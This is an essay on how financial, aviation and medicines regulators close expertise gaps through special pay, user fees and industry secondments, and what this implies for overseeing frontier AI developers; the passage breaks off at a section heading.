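# How regulators of banks, aircraft and medicines obtain technical expertise, and what carries over to frontier AI

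## What an expertise gap is and where three regulators met one

Public regulators give banks, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies permission to operate or sell, check that they follow the rules, and can withdraw that permission. To do this they have to judge technical claims, for example that a trading portfolio will rarely lose more than a certain sum in a day, that an aeroplane can still fly after an engine fails, or that a drug lowers blood pressure without harming the liver. The people best able to judge such a claim usually work for the company making it. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and medicines regulators have tried for decades to narrow this knowledge gap by paying more, borrowing staff, running their own laboratories or handing part of the work to the firms themselves. Governments now face the same problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the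 most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that almost all the relevant expertise is inside those companies.

### Holding the document without being able to judge it

An expertise gap is a regulator's inability to judge technical claims that the regulated firm can judge, even when the regulator has the documents. It differs from an information gap, which is a lack of access to facts that the firm holds, however skilled the regulator's staff are. A law that compels disclosure can close an information gap without narrowing the expertise gap.

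The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had the documents in the Bernard Madoff case. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid clients' withdrawals with other clients' deposits and reported trades that never happened. Between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him, according to its Inspector General's findings, excerpted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. One complaint included an analysis of the operation, but the enforcement staff "failed to appreciate the significance of the analysis" and reacted almost immediately with disbelief, according to a finding quoted by Courthouse News.

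Some of the SEC's teams consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of trading in shares and options, according to the law firm Cooley's account of the findings. One team looked for front-running (trading ahead of a client's order) because, its supervisor explained, that was what the team knew about. An expertise gap can therefore affect which questions a regulator asks, as well as how well it answers them. In May 2006, two days before the staff took Madoff's testimony, one of them called an official at the NASD, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, with what the official later described as extremely basic questions about options. The official advised more preparation, but the staff went ahead with the testimony.

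A shortage of staff, meaning too few competent people for the work, explains little of the SEC's failure to uncover Madoff's fraud, since the agency conducted three examinations and two investigations. A lack of independence also explains little, since the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that financial or other improper ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work.

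Ignorance of options only partly explains the SEC's failure, because its staff also did not follow through on checks with third parties. Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository through which he claimed to clear his trades. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected this to expose him, but nobody called the company. On another occasion, a financial institution told the SEC that Madoff's account showed no transactions for the period in question, and an assistant director assumed that he must have traded through a foreign broker. Such checks take more persistence than mathematics, so hiring a few experienced options traders might not have been enough if the agency still left such replies unexamined.

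### Capture, and why learning from firms can raise the risk of it

A regulator is captured when incentives, a shared outlook or dependence on firms' information shifts its decisions towards the interests of the firms it oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use a stricter definition, under which capture exists only where regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

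Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for diagnosing capture because they think observers do it too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars and politicians have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is only one interested observer's prediction. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Evidence of influence is therefore not enough reason to scrap a scheme.

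The most familiar route to regulatory capture is through material incentives. An agency may depend on firms for its funds, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The evidence that job prospects make officials lenient is mixed. Pagliari (2012), in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, notes that some researchers have found firms more likely to hire tougher supervisors, which would give officials who want those jobs a reason to be strict.

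Shared culture can influence regulators without any payment. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that before 2008 the financial sector won over US agencies partly by persuading them that deregulation served the public. In ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. Firms need not plan any of this, so much of it would probably fail Carpenter and Moss's intent test.

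An expertise gap leads most directly to an agency's dependence on the firm for information. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on interest groups that inundate an agency with complex submissions, and Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but lack the means to read a firm's submissions sceptically. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, considers technically complex sectors especially prone to this dependence. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a formal model of it. In the model, the firm knows what each policy would do, the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's own efforts, and a legislature must decide whether to give such an agency the power to regulate at all.

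Pagliari describes a paradox in which financial regulators need constant, close contact with firms to keep up with changing markets, but that contact also exposes them to undue influence. Someone hired from a bank brings its assumptions as well as its techniques, and an examiner who works inside a bank for years comes to see its staff as colleagues. An article in The Conversation calls some cultural capture unavoidable in bank supervision, because supervisors and bankers need to have similar expertise and share it.

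Keeping a distance from companies does not solve the problem, because an agency that cannot judge a submission has to rely on the company that wrote it. More expertise can make a regulator less dependent on a firm for information but more influenced by the firm's culture. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the regulator acquires the expertise and whether it keeps any. Von Knebel warns that arrangements that give an agency access to outside knowledge without building its own may deepen its dependence over time.

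### What the regulators decide

A bank funds itself partly with deposits and other debt and partly with capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital in proportion to the bank's risks. In the simpler method, the regulator publishes a risk weight for each kind of asset, and the bank uses these weights to calculate its requirement. In the other, the bank builds an internal model, a statistical model of its own risk, and asks the supervisor for permission to use it to set the requirement. For trading portfolios, the usual output was for a long time value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank puts its one-day VaR at $50 million with a probability of 1%, it expects a larger loss on about one trading day in a hundred. A lower estimate means less capital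 and more room to trade, so the bank has a reason to prefer low estimates, and the supervisor has to judge whether to trust the model. In 2004 the SEC let major investment banks calculate their capital with internal models in exchange for new oversight powers over them, which Kwak writes the SEC essentially did not use.

Bank supervisors usually have the right to inspect the banks they oversee. Under the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), a standard that banking supervisors from many countries endorsed, a supervisor should have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records. Supervision starts with a licence and continues for as long as the bank operates, with no single later point at which the supervisor declares the bank safe.

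Aviation does have several such moments. A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. The company and the authority settle which safety requirements apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight test. The company produces the evidence, and someone with official authority then has to find that it suffices for each requirement. The factory needs a separate approval. Finally, each aeroplane needs an airworthiness certificate, which attests that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. A new airliner requires so many findings that the US authority leaves a large share of them to the manufacturer's own employees, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

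A company tests a medicine for years before asking a regulator to approve it. It starts in the laboratory and in animals, obtains permission to try the compound in people, and then usually runs three phases of clinical trial: small studies of safety and dose, larger ones that look for an effect, and even larger ones that compare the medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment. It submits the results and details of how it makes the medicine. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists at the regulator decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. American reviewers normally receive data on individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analysis instead of relying on its summary.

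Officials in the three fields therefore review quite different evidence. A drug reviewer has a finished experiment, often with a comparison group. An aircraft certification engineer has tests and calculations about failures that should almost never happen. A bank supervisor has a market forecast, and markets may change once everyone relies on similar forecasts.

| Regulator | What it oversees | Main power |
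|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | US bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system | Examines them, sets capital requirements, orders corrections |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | US national banks | Grants the bank's charter, examines it, orders corrections |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US securities firms, investment advisers and exchanges | Registers and examines them, brings enforcement cases |
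| Financial Services Authority (FSA), until 2013 | UK banks, insurers and financial markets | Authorised firms and supervised both their soundness and their conduct |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), from 2013 | Soundness of UK banks, insurers and the largest investment firms | Authorises them, sets capital requirements, permits internal models |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), from 2013 | Conduct of UK financial firms and markets | Authorises many firms, investigates and fines them |
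| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | US civil aviation | Certifies the design, the factory and each aeroplane; can ground a fleet |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | EU civil aviation | Certifies the design, while national authorities certify each aeroplane |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | US medicines, among other products | Approves a medicine before sale and can withdraw the approval |
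| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Medicines for the whole EU market | Assesses a medicine and recommends a decision, which the European Commission takes |

### The remedies and how to judge them

These regulators have tried seven main remedies.

- Special pay authority is a legal power to pay staff above the ordinary government scale, and some agencies cover the cost with user fees, which are charges on the regulated firms.
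- A secondment brings someone into the regulator for a limited time while that person keeps a job, or a right to return, at another employer.
- A resident examiner is a bank supervisor who has a continuous assignment to one bank and often works on its premises.
- Backtesting compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened, so a supervisor can judge the model by its record without rebuilding it.
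- In-house laboratories keep a regulator's scientists at the bench, and the FDA's researcher-reviewers both run experiments and assess product applications.
- Pooling lets the EMA draw on the assessors of national agencies, with one committee member, the rapporteur, whose agency leads the scientific assessment of a medicine for the whole EU.
- Delegation authorises people outside the regulator to make official findings on its behalf, as in the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside a company performs certification functions.

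Four measures help in judging them: current knowledge, independence, capacity, and the ability to check the work of others. All four have a basis in the Core Principles, which the Basel Committee notes are used by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to assess countries. The principles cover only banking, so applying them to aircraft and medicines is a modest extension.

Current knowledge means that staff understand the technology as firms use it now. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to review their skills regularly, taking emerging risks into account, and to fill any gaps. Independence means that staff can reach a conclusion the firm dislikes and act on it, which depends partly on how the regulator is funded. Kwak writes that the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator of savings institutions, seemed to court fee-paying firms with the promise of lax regulation.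 Capacity covers the number of staff, their time and their tools. The Basel Committee includes salary scales that attract and retain qualified staff among the resources a supervisor needs.

A regulator most needs the ability to check others' work when it buys or borrows its expertise. The Basel Committee allows supervisors to use outside experts but forbids them to outsource their responsibilities. Supervisors must assess whether the expert suits the task, how good the work is and what biases may influence it. An agency needs some knowledge of its own to do that, so it cannot contract out the whole job, even to good contractors.

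The measures can conflict. A secondee from a trading desk may bring fresh knowledge but also divided loyalties, and delegation adds capacity but gives the regulator more of other people's work to check. Disasters are an unreliable guide to which effect was stronger. Kwak points out that bad outcomes do not prove a policy bad, because outcomes depend partly on chance. By the same reasoning, a decade without disasters does not prove a regulator competent. Better evidence includes how many specialist posts were vacant, which errors the staff found or missed, and what their superiors did when staff reported an error.

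## Special pay scales and the industry fees that fund them

The General Schedule sets pay for most US government employees according to their grade and adds a percentage that varies by city. Congress let the financial regulators leave this pay scale because the ordinary rules could stop them from recruiting and keeping the people they most needed. In *Financial Regulators* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ten of these regulators had used that freedom.

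British regulators had the same trouble. *A crisis in regulatory recruitment*, an editorial for operational risk managers, describes an executive who turned down a post at the FSA because a job in industry paid far better. The writer had heard the same story at least four times in six months. Supervisors were about to start validating banks' own models of operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. The banks were still struggling to build them, and the people who turned down the regulator could have judged the models. A handful of conversations is thin evidence, though, and pay may be the easiest reason to give for refusing a job.

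### How one regulator's pay depends on another's

The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA) covered six agencies, including the OCC, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Each agency sets its own pay but, under the wording that OpenJurist reproduces, must tell Congress and the heads of the other agencies what it pays and "seek to maintain comparability". Congress wanted to keep the agencies from competing with each other for employees, so the benchmark is what other regulators pay. The rule does not require agencies to keep up with pay at banks.

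FIRREA does not define comparability, so the agencies defined it themselves. The FDIC tried to keep its pay for each occupation and grade within 10% of the average at the FIRREA agencies, while the Farm Credit Administration, which oversees agricultural lenders, aimed to match the average at other financial regulators. Most of the ten agencies hired consultants to survey pay elsewhere, and some of the surveys included private firms. The OCC and OTS introduced their first pay programmes under the rule in January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991).

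The SEC did not gain similar pay powers until January 2002. The U.S. Code now lets it set basic pay without regard to the General Schedule and offer any type of benefit that a FIRREA agency provides or could lawfully provide. It must consult those agencies and try to keep its pay and benefits comparable with theirs, but they have no such duty toward the SEC. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, similar terms four months later. In 2010 Congress added the new consumer finance bureau to the FIRREA list and removed the OTS, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. The FAA and the FDA have their own pay powers under separate laws.

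The CFTC's pay had lagged that of the FIRREA agencies by 25%, and its 2003 pay schedule raised base pay by 20% for all eligible employees. If an examiner at a FIRREA agency earned $100,000, 25% more than the equivalent at the CFTC, the raise would have taken the CFTC examiner from $80,000 to $96,000. If GAO instead measured the gap as a percentage of the higher salary, the raise would have been from $75,000 to $90,000.

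The regulators also set their own city pay supplements. GAO's figures for fiscal year 2006, as percentages of base pay, show how much these could differ from the ordinary federal rate.

| City | Ordinary federal rate | OCC | OTS | FDIC | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 22.97 | 23.00 | 33.20 | 21.19 | 24.92 |
| San Francisco | 28.68 | 28.00 | 46.70 | 32.41 | 25.14 |
| Washington | 17.50 | 8.00 | 25.90 | 13.30 | 17.50 |
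| Dallas | 16.39 | 3.00 | no office | 9.20 | 12.92 |

Someone in San Francisco with a base salary of $100,000 would have received $128,680 with the ordinary supplement and $146,700 with the OTS's. The OCC also set its own base pay, so its low supplements for Washington and Dallas do not mean that its staff there earned less than other federal employees.

Pay still differed widely between regulators under the comparability rule. In 2006 examiners and investigators at the CFTC earned $83,501 on average before the city supplement. Adding the New York supplement, the highest the CFTC paid, would bring that to about $102,700. Examiners and financial analysts at the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, averaged $131,294 in total. Part of the difference may reflect seniority or a different mix of jobs. Agency officials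 told GAO that identical compensation packages had never been the goal, and that budgets and when each agency came under the rule also contributed to the differences.

The case of the OTS suggests that better pay may not produce a tougher regulator. Its supplements were the highest of the four agencies in every city in the table where it had an office, yet Kwak suspected it of courting firms. Good pay may help an agency hire people who understand a bank's books, but it does not make their superiors more receptive to their findings.

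### Whether people stayed

Between fiscal years 1990 and 2006, 15,627 people left nine of the regulators voluntarily. This count excludes retirements and the Federal Reserve, for which GAO had no data. Of these people, 13,433, or 86%, left the federal government. Very few went to another financial regulator. The number who did was highest in 1991, at 97 of 1,229 leavers, and lowest in 1997, at 16 of 1,362. Some officials believed that the comparability rules had probably helped to keep such moves rare.

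They may be right, but GAO's data are not enough to establish it. The data begin less than two months after FIRREA became law, and the OCC and OTS had their new pay programmes in place by early 1991, so there is hardly any earlier data for comparison. GAO saw no discernible trend in moves between regulators. The SEC and the CFTC had no comparability rule until 2002, which would make them a natural comparison group for the agencies that had one from 1989, but GAO counted departures and did not try to estimate the rule's effect.

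The larger loss was to employers outside the federal government, and FIRREA was poorly suited to preventing it. Officials named private firms as their main competitors, although none of the nine agencies tracked where departing employees went. Total resignations fell over the period, but so did the number of employees, at least in the early years, from 19,796 across the nine agencies in 1991 to 15,400 in 1997. Voluntary departures were about 6% of the workforce in 1991 and 9% in 1997. Those two years were chosen for another purpose and are not enough to establish a trend. The percentages also do not show how many specialist posts were vacant or whether the people who left were the ones a regulator most needed to keep.

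An agency with its own pay scale can also reward its best people and withhold raises from its worst, but the regulators used this power cautiously. They rated fewer than 3% of employees below the "successful" level, and the OTS put nobody in its bottom two categories. The SEC gave every employee a 2.1% raise in its 2005 cycle regardless of performance. It also didn't finish rating its senior officers that year, because it had no money for the bonuses tied to the ratings. These included officers in its Enforcement Division, which was then handling the Madoff complaints. When the division's staff questioned Madoff in May 2006, the SEC had held its special pay authority for more than four years, but the team still had no one who understood options. The SEC might have done worse without that authority.

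A regulator can add staff without raising pay. GlobalCapital reported that the FSA took on more than 1,000 people in the year to April 2011 while freezing the pay of general staff for the second year running. Hiring more people adds capacity, but it does not show that they can follow a bank's mathematics. In the same article, the economist Myron Scholes argued that a complicated financial system needs regulators who pay enough to attract people able to understand it, and that relying on public spirit is not enough. Well-paid experts also misjudge risk, as they did at Long-Term Capital Management, the failed hedge fund where Scholes was a director.

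The benefits of working at a regulator, beyond salary, depend on a person's profession, as the corporate law professor Luca Enriques argues in *The HR Challenge of FinTech for Financial Regulators* on Oxford Law Blogs. A lawyer who spends a few years at a securities regulator learns how its officials think, makes contacts there, and can charge clients more afterwards. Banking supervisors have found economists easier to recruit, partly because central banks already employ excellent ones. A software engineer gives up more to take a government job and gains much less from it, since knowing an agency's habits does little to improve the code they write later. Enriques cites a former head of human resources at Google who claimed that a top engineer is worth 300 times an average one. That figure is more a boast than a measurement, but the argument holds as long as talent varies much more among engineers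 than among lawyers.

If Enriques is right, a pay scale that works for lawyers and economists could still fail for engineers. He argues that buying software from outside would not solve the problem either, because a regulator needs good engineers to choose the supplier and question its work. Hiring people who build frontier AI models seems likely to be at least as hard, and a later section covers their salaries.

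### What drug companies pay and what the FDA promises

Since 1992 the FDA has paid for part of its higher salaries and larger staff with fees from the companies whose drugs it reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), a company pays a fee for certain applications and a separate programme fee for certain approved products, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists the fiscal year 2027 fees as $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, half that for one without, and $416,857 per product for the programme fee. A company that submits one application with clinical data and owes the programme fee on five products will pay about $6.7 million.

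The FDA bases these rates on the resources it needs and the number of applications it expects, so total revenue can rise while each fee falls. For 2027, base revenue rose almost 6%, to $1.52 billion before adjustments, while the fee for an application with clinical data fell 1.7%. By law, the fees add to the money Congress appropriates for drug review and cannot replace it.

In return, the FDA agreed in 1992 to meet performance goals and maintain specific staffing levels, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026). The best-known goals are deadlines for deciding on new drugs. The deadline for an ordinary drug was originally twelve months and became ten in 1997. The deadline for a priority drug, one that promises a significant advance over existing treatments, is six months. By 2008 the agency was promising to approve or refuse 90% of new drugs within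 these limits, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Reviews became much faster. KFF Health News reports that they took an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. In the *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wants the fees renewed, compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. This comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because a few very slow reviews raise an average but barely change a median.

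The Chamber calls the change a direct result of PDUFA, and Holland & Knight write that increased staffing contributed to it. Both claims are plausible, and the size of the fall makes it hard to believe the programme had no effect. But the FDA received money for more reviewers and a set of deadlines at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the years before and after. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because more reviewers should improve the scrutiny of an application, while a deadline may cut it short.

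### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter published a study of this danger in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They used approval times for every new molecular entity (a drug with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They examined how the timing of approvals changed once the deadlines came in, and whether drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others.

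The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, called the gap between the two sets of data considerable and said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Officials added that they had recently relaxed their rules on meeting the deadlines.

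Carpenter conceded that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data, added more recent drugs and found the same pattern. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, so the correction narrowed the gap.

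The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few of them would noticeably change the result. The correction also didn't settle every disagreement. In Carpenter's data, 28% of the drugs fall near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides were counting different things.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) returned to the question with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It first checked whether the deadlines changed when drugs were approved. Under the twelve-month deadline, approvals bunched in the twelfth month and then dropped off. After the deadline moved to ten months, approvals bunched in the tenth. That shift is hard to explain by anything in the drugs themselves.

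They then compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before it with drugs approved at any other time. They adjusted for the year of submission, the disease, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same condition, and the company's record of earlier approvals. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, for example, about 15% of the deadline drugs would. Safety alerts were also more common for the deadline drugs. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often too, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

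Carpenter and colleagues matched deadline drugs with similar ones, but they accept that an observational study cannot rule out hidden differences between the two groups. For example, troublesome drugs may take longer to review, so that they reach the deadline and also cause harm later. The comparison group provides some evidence against this explanation, because it includes drugs approved well after the deadline, which should have been among the worst if difficulty explained everything.

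It is less certain how a deadline might do harm. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and had to rush to finish drug labels at the end of the review. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees less often on drugs reviewed under the deadline system than on earlier drugs. Within that system, drugs approved near the deadline also seemed less likely to go to a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

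On balance, the evidence favours a real deadline effect, though its size is uncertain. The effect comes from the timetable, and an agency could charge the same fees with looser deadlines. Because Carpenter and colleagues compare drugs within the deadline era, their results do not show whether American medicines became less safe overall after 1992. They also do not count the patients who gained from earlier treatment. For the next version of PDUFA, the FDA has proposed loosening the timetable slightly by allowing a single extension of the goal date to deal with problems that its inspectors find at a factory (Mondaq, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

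### Whether the fees make the FDA dependent

Opponents of PDUFA argued from the start that it created a conflict of interest, because an agency that needs drug companies' money may hesitate to displease them. The usual answer is that the fee pays for a review and does not guarantee approval, a point the consultant Steven Grossman made to BioSpace in September 2026 (*Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*).

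Grossman's answer works well against the cruder form of the charge, that a company buys its own approval. Firms also fund several financial regulators, and the example of the OTS suggests that such funding becomes dangerous when firms can choose their regulator. Savings institutions had some choice, so an agency lost income when firms left, which gave it a reason to be lenient. But a company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States has to go to the FDA, so the FDA has little to fear from annoying it. A compulsory levy on every firm in a sector with no rival regulator should be fairly safe for the same reason.

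The industry as a whole has more leverage than any one company, because the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry before each renewal. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 followed more than a year of these talks, as well as consultations with other interested parties, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The current authority expires on 30 September 2027, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a lapse could slow reviews. The Chamber also complains that the FDA too often turns down applications it eventually approves, and supports an outside assessment of how the agency conducts first reviews.

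Companies help decide in these talks what the FDA measures itself by, so they can benefit without influencing any single verdict. Carpenter and colleagues explain that everyone can see a missed deadline and the agency quickly loses resources for it, while the harm from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. This gives an agency a reason to favour speed even if every reviewer is honest.

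This is real dependence, but it is not capture under the strict test that Carpenter himself helped write. Patient advocates also wanted faster decisions, and a policy that gets medicines to sick people sooner does not obviously depart from the public interest. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that patients, and perhaps drug companies, may have suffered losses that they did not foresee when the deadlines were introduced.

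Fees do not protect the FDA's judgement from its own leadership, either. BioSpace reports that over the two years to September 2026, the agency reversed guidance it had given developers of rare-disease treatments under earlier leaders, and that some of its recommendations changed again after Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, the head of its biologics centre, left in the spring. A company may pay for a prompt review by competent staff and still find that the standard has changed. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 includes commitments to make the hiring and retention of reviewers more transparent. If the FDA publishes enough detail, outsiders could check whether the fees fill specialist posts and keep people in them. GAO's counts of departures did not make that possible for the financial regulators.

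## Secondments from industry into financial regulators

A regulator that cannot match private salaries can try to borrow staff, such as accountants, lawyers or bankers, on secondment from firms that expect them back. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA secondments boost staffing levels*, the FSA had around 50 secondments at the time of its first annual meeting, and its chairman wanted major firms to lend it more people. He also said the FSA still had to settle questions about confidentiality, because it handles market-sensitive information.

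### How a secondee differs from other outside experts

Someone who leaves a bank to join a regulator permanently may keep old friends and assumptions, but the regulator now decides their salary and promotion. The FCA told a House of Lords committee in 2025 that it had recruited 21 outsiders to its senior leadership since April 2023. Nine came from the private sector, and another four came from public bodies but had experience of financial and professional services. Half of the FCA's top 50 leaders had private-sector experience in financial and professional services. The FCA was hosting only 14 secondees at the time, so it probably gets much more of its industry knowledge from recruits than from secondees.

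Like a secondment, a fellowship lasts for a fixed term, but the fellow usually joins the regulator's own staff. The SEC's Professional Accounting Fellows, for example, spend about two years in the office of its chief accountant, working on how companies should apply accounting rules. A fellow who has resigned from an audit firm with no promise of a job afterwards is in much the same position as an ordinary recruit, but if everyone expects the firm to take the fellow back, the arrangement is effectively a secondment.

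A consultant does a piece of work for the regulator but remains an employee of the consulting firm. The regulator can specify the result and refuse to pay for a bad one, but it has little say over how the consultant works day to day, and its own staff may learn little from the job.

British financial regulators can also order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert, often from an accounting or consulting firm, examines part of a company's business and reports to the regulator. The company pays, so the regulator can commission more work than its own budget would cover. Unlike a secondee, who works inside the regulator and sees how it handles many companies, a skilled person works inside one company and sees little of the regulator's internal business.

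The main weakness of a skilled person review is that the consulting firm carrying it out also wants ordinary work from banks, and could lose clients by writing a scathing report. The regulator can reduce this risk by approving or choosing the firm itself, but it still needs its own staff who can recognise when a report is too lenient on the company.

### Who pays, and what the secondee may see

The FSA paid nearly £500,000 for 32 secondees in one financial year, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA pay half a million pounds for firms’ secondees* (2010). They came from three large accounting firms, the law firms Herbert Smith and Clifford Chance, and the bank Standard Chartered. At less than £16,000 each, they cost far less than a year of an experienced City lawyer's time, so either most of the postings were short or the firms kept paying part of the salaries.

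It matters who pays a secondee's salary. A firm that lends an employee and keeps paying the salary is making a gift to a regulator that may have to judge it or its clients, unless the regulator reimburses it. The FCA raises its money through levies on the firms it regulates, so the industry bears the cost either way, but levies spread that cost across the whole sector instead of making one firm the regulator's benefactor.

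The length of a secondment affects how much knowledge the regulator keeps. The FCA has said only that its secondments last for "a managed period of time". A few months may be enough for one technical job, such as going through an unfamiliar valuation model. But secondees need some of that time to learn how the regulator works, and when they leave, the regulator loses their knowledge unless they have taught it to colleagues. The regulator would keep more from a posting of several years, but the secondee would then be close to a permanent employee with a conflict of interest.

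A risk manager seconded from a bank to its regulator should not supervise her own employer, because she would be judging her colleagues and her boss. She also should not read the confidential files of rival banks, because she will soon be competing with them again. Together, these two restrictions exclude most of the supervisory work where her knowledge would be most useful. She could still help draft guidance or train examiners, and some regulators may find that help worth having.

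Secondees from accounting firms raise a different difficulty, because their employers audit or advise many banks. A rule that keeps secondees away only from their employer's own affairs is too narrow, but one that covers every client of a large accounting firm may leave them few large banks to work on. In 2014 the FCA took in 25 people from the Big Four (Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and EY) and sent five of its own staff to them, according to Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* (2015). The FCA denied that this created a conflict of interest.

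The FCA based its defence on two documents that every secondee must sign, a code of conduct and a confidentiality agreement. It does not intend the agreement to stop secondees from using what they gained from the posting when they return to their firm. They may use and pass on general information about the FCA's policies and practices, but may not disclose internal workings that the FCA or another public body could reasonably expect to remain confidential.

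The FCA probably could not demand much more. People cannot unlearn how officials read a certain kind of application, and a firm that expected its employee to bring nothing back would have little reason to lend one. But accounting and law firms sell general knowledge of how a regulator behaves. Without opening a confidential file, a secondee might notice that supervisors rarely question a particular assumption in banks' models, which is worth money to every bank that makes the assumption.

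The Bank of England's *Declaration of secrecy*, which also covers PRA work, has stricter wording. It requires "the strictest secrecy" about information of any kind that people acquire through their duties about the affairs of the Bank, the PRA or the organisations they deal with. Read literally, this would cover the unquestioned assumption too. It would be hard to enforce, because the regulator would have to prove that a piece of advice came from the person's time there and not from general experience.

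### How much British regulators borrow

In its report *Growing pains*, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee recommended that the FCA and the PRA explore a formal system of secondments in both directions, so that supervisors would understand in practice how financial firms work. The committee recognised the risks of capture and of leaks of commercial information but thought the regulators could put suitable protections in place.

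The two regulators were cautious. The FCA replied that it saw value in secondments and would consider more to and from industry, subject to conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Besides the 14 people it was hosting, it had 28 of its own staff on secondment to other regulators in Britain and abroad, government departments and the legal sector, so sending supervisors into banks in any number would have been a real change.

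The PRA turned down a large formal scheme. Woods (2026), then its chief executive, wrote to the committee that the PRA already exchanged staff with regulated firms, other regulators and central banks, and used senior advisers with long industry experience. He thought a bigger scheme could bring material risks of conflicts of interest, capture and leaks. He preferred to borrow selectively and build up the PRA's own staff, and he did not propose to match private pay. But the PRA was cutting about 140 full-time posts that year, just under 10% of its workforce. This gives it more reason to borrow expertise, but leaves fewer permanent staff to supervise the people it borrows.

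The published counts measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The FSA's early figure of 50 was a count at one moment, its 32 in 2010 were the secondees it paid for over a year, and the FCA's 25 in 2014 came from the Big Four alone. All three are small compared with the more than 1,000 staff the FSA took on in a single year soon after it paid for those 32. The counts also don't show what the secondees worked on or whether they found anything the permanent staff had missed, and without knowing this we can't say that secondments narrowed the expertise gap.

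### Whether the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient

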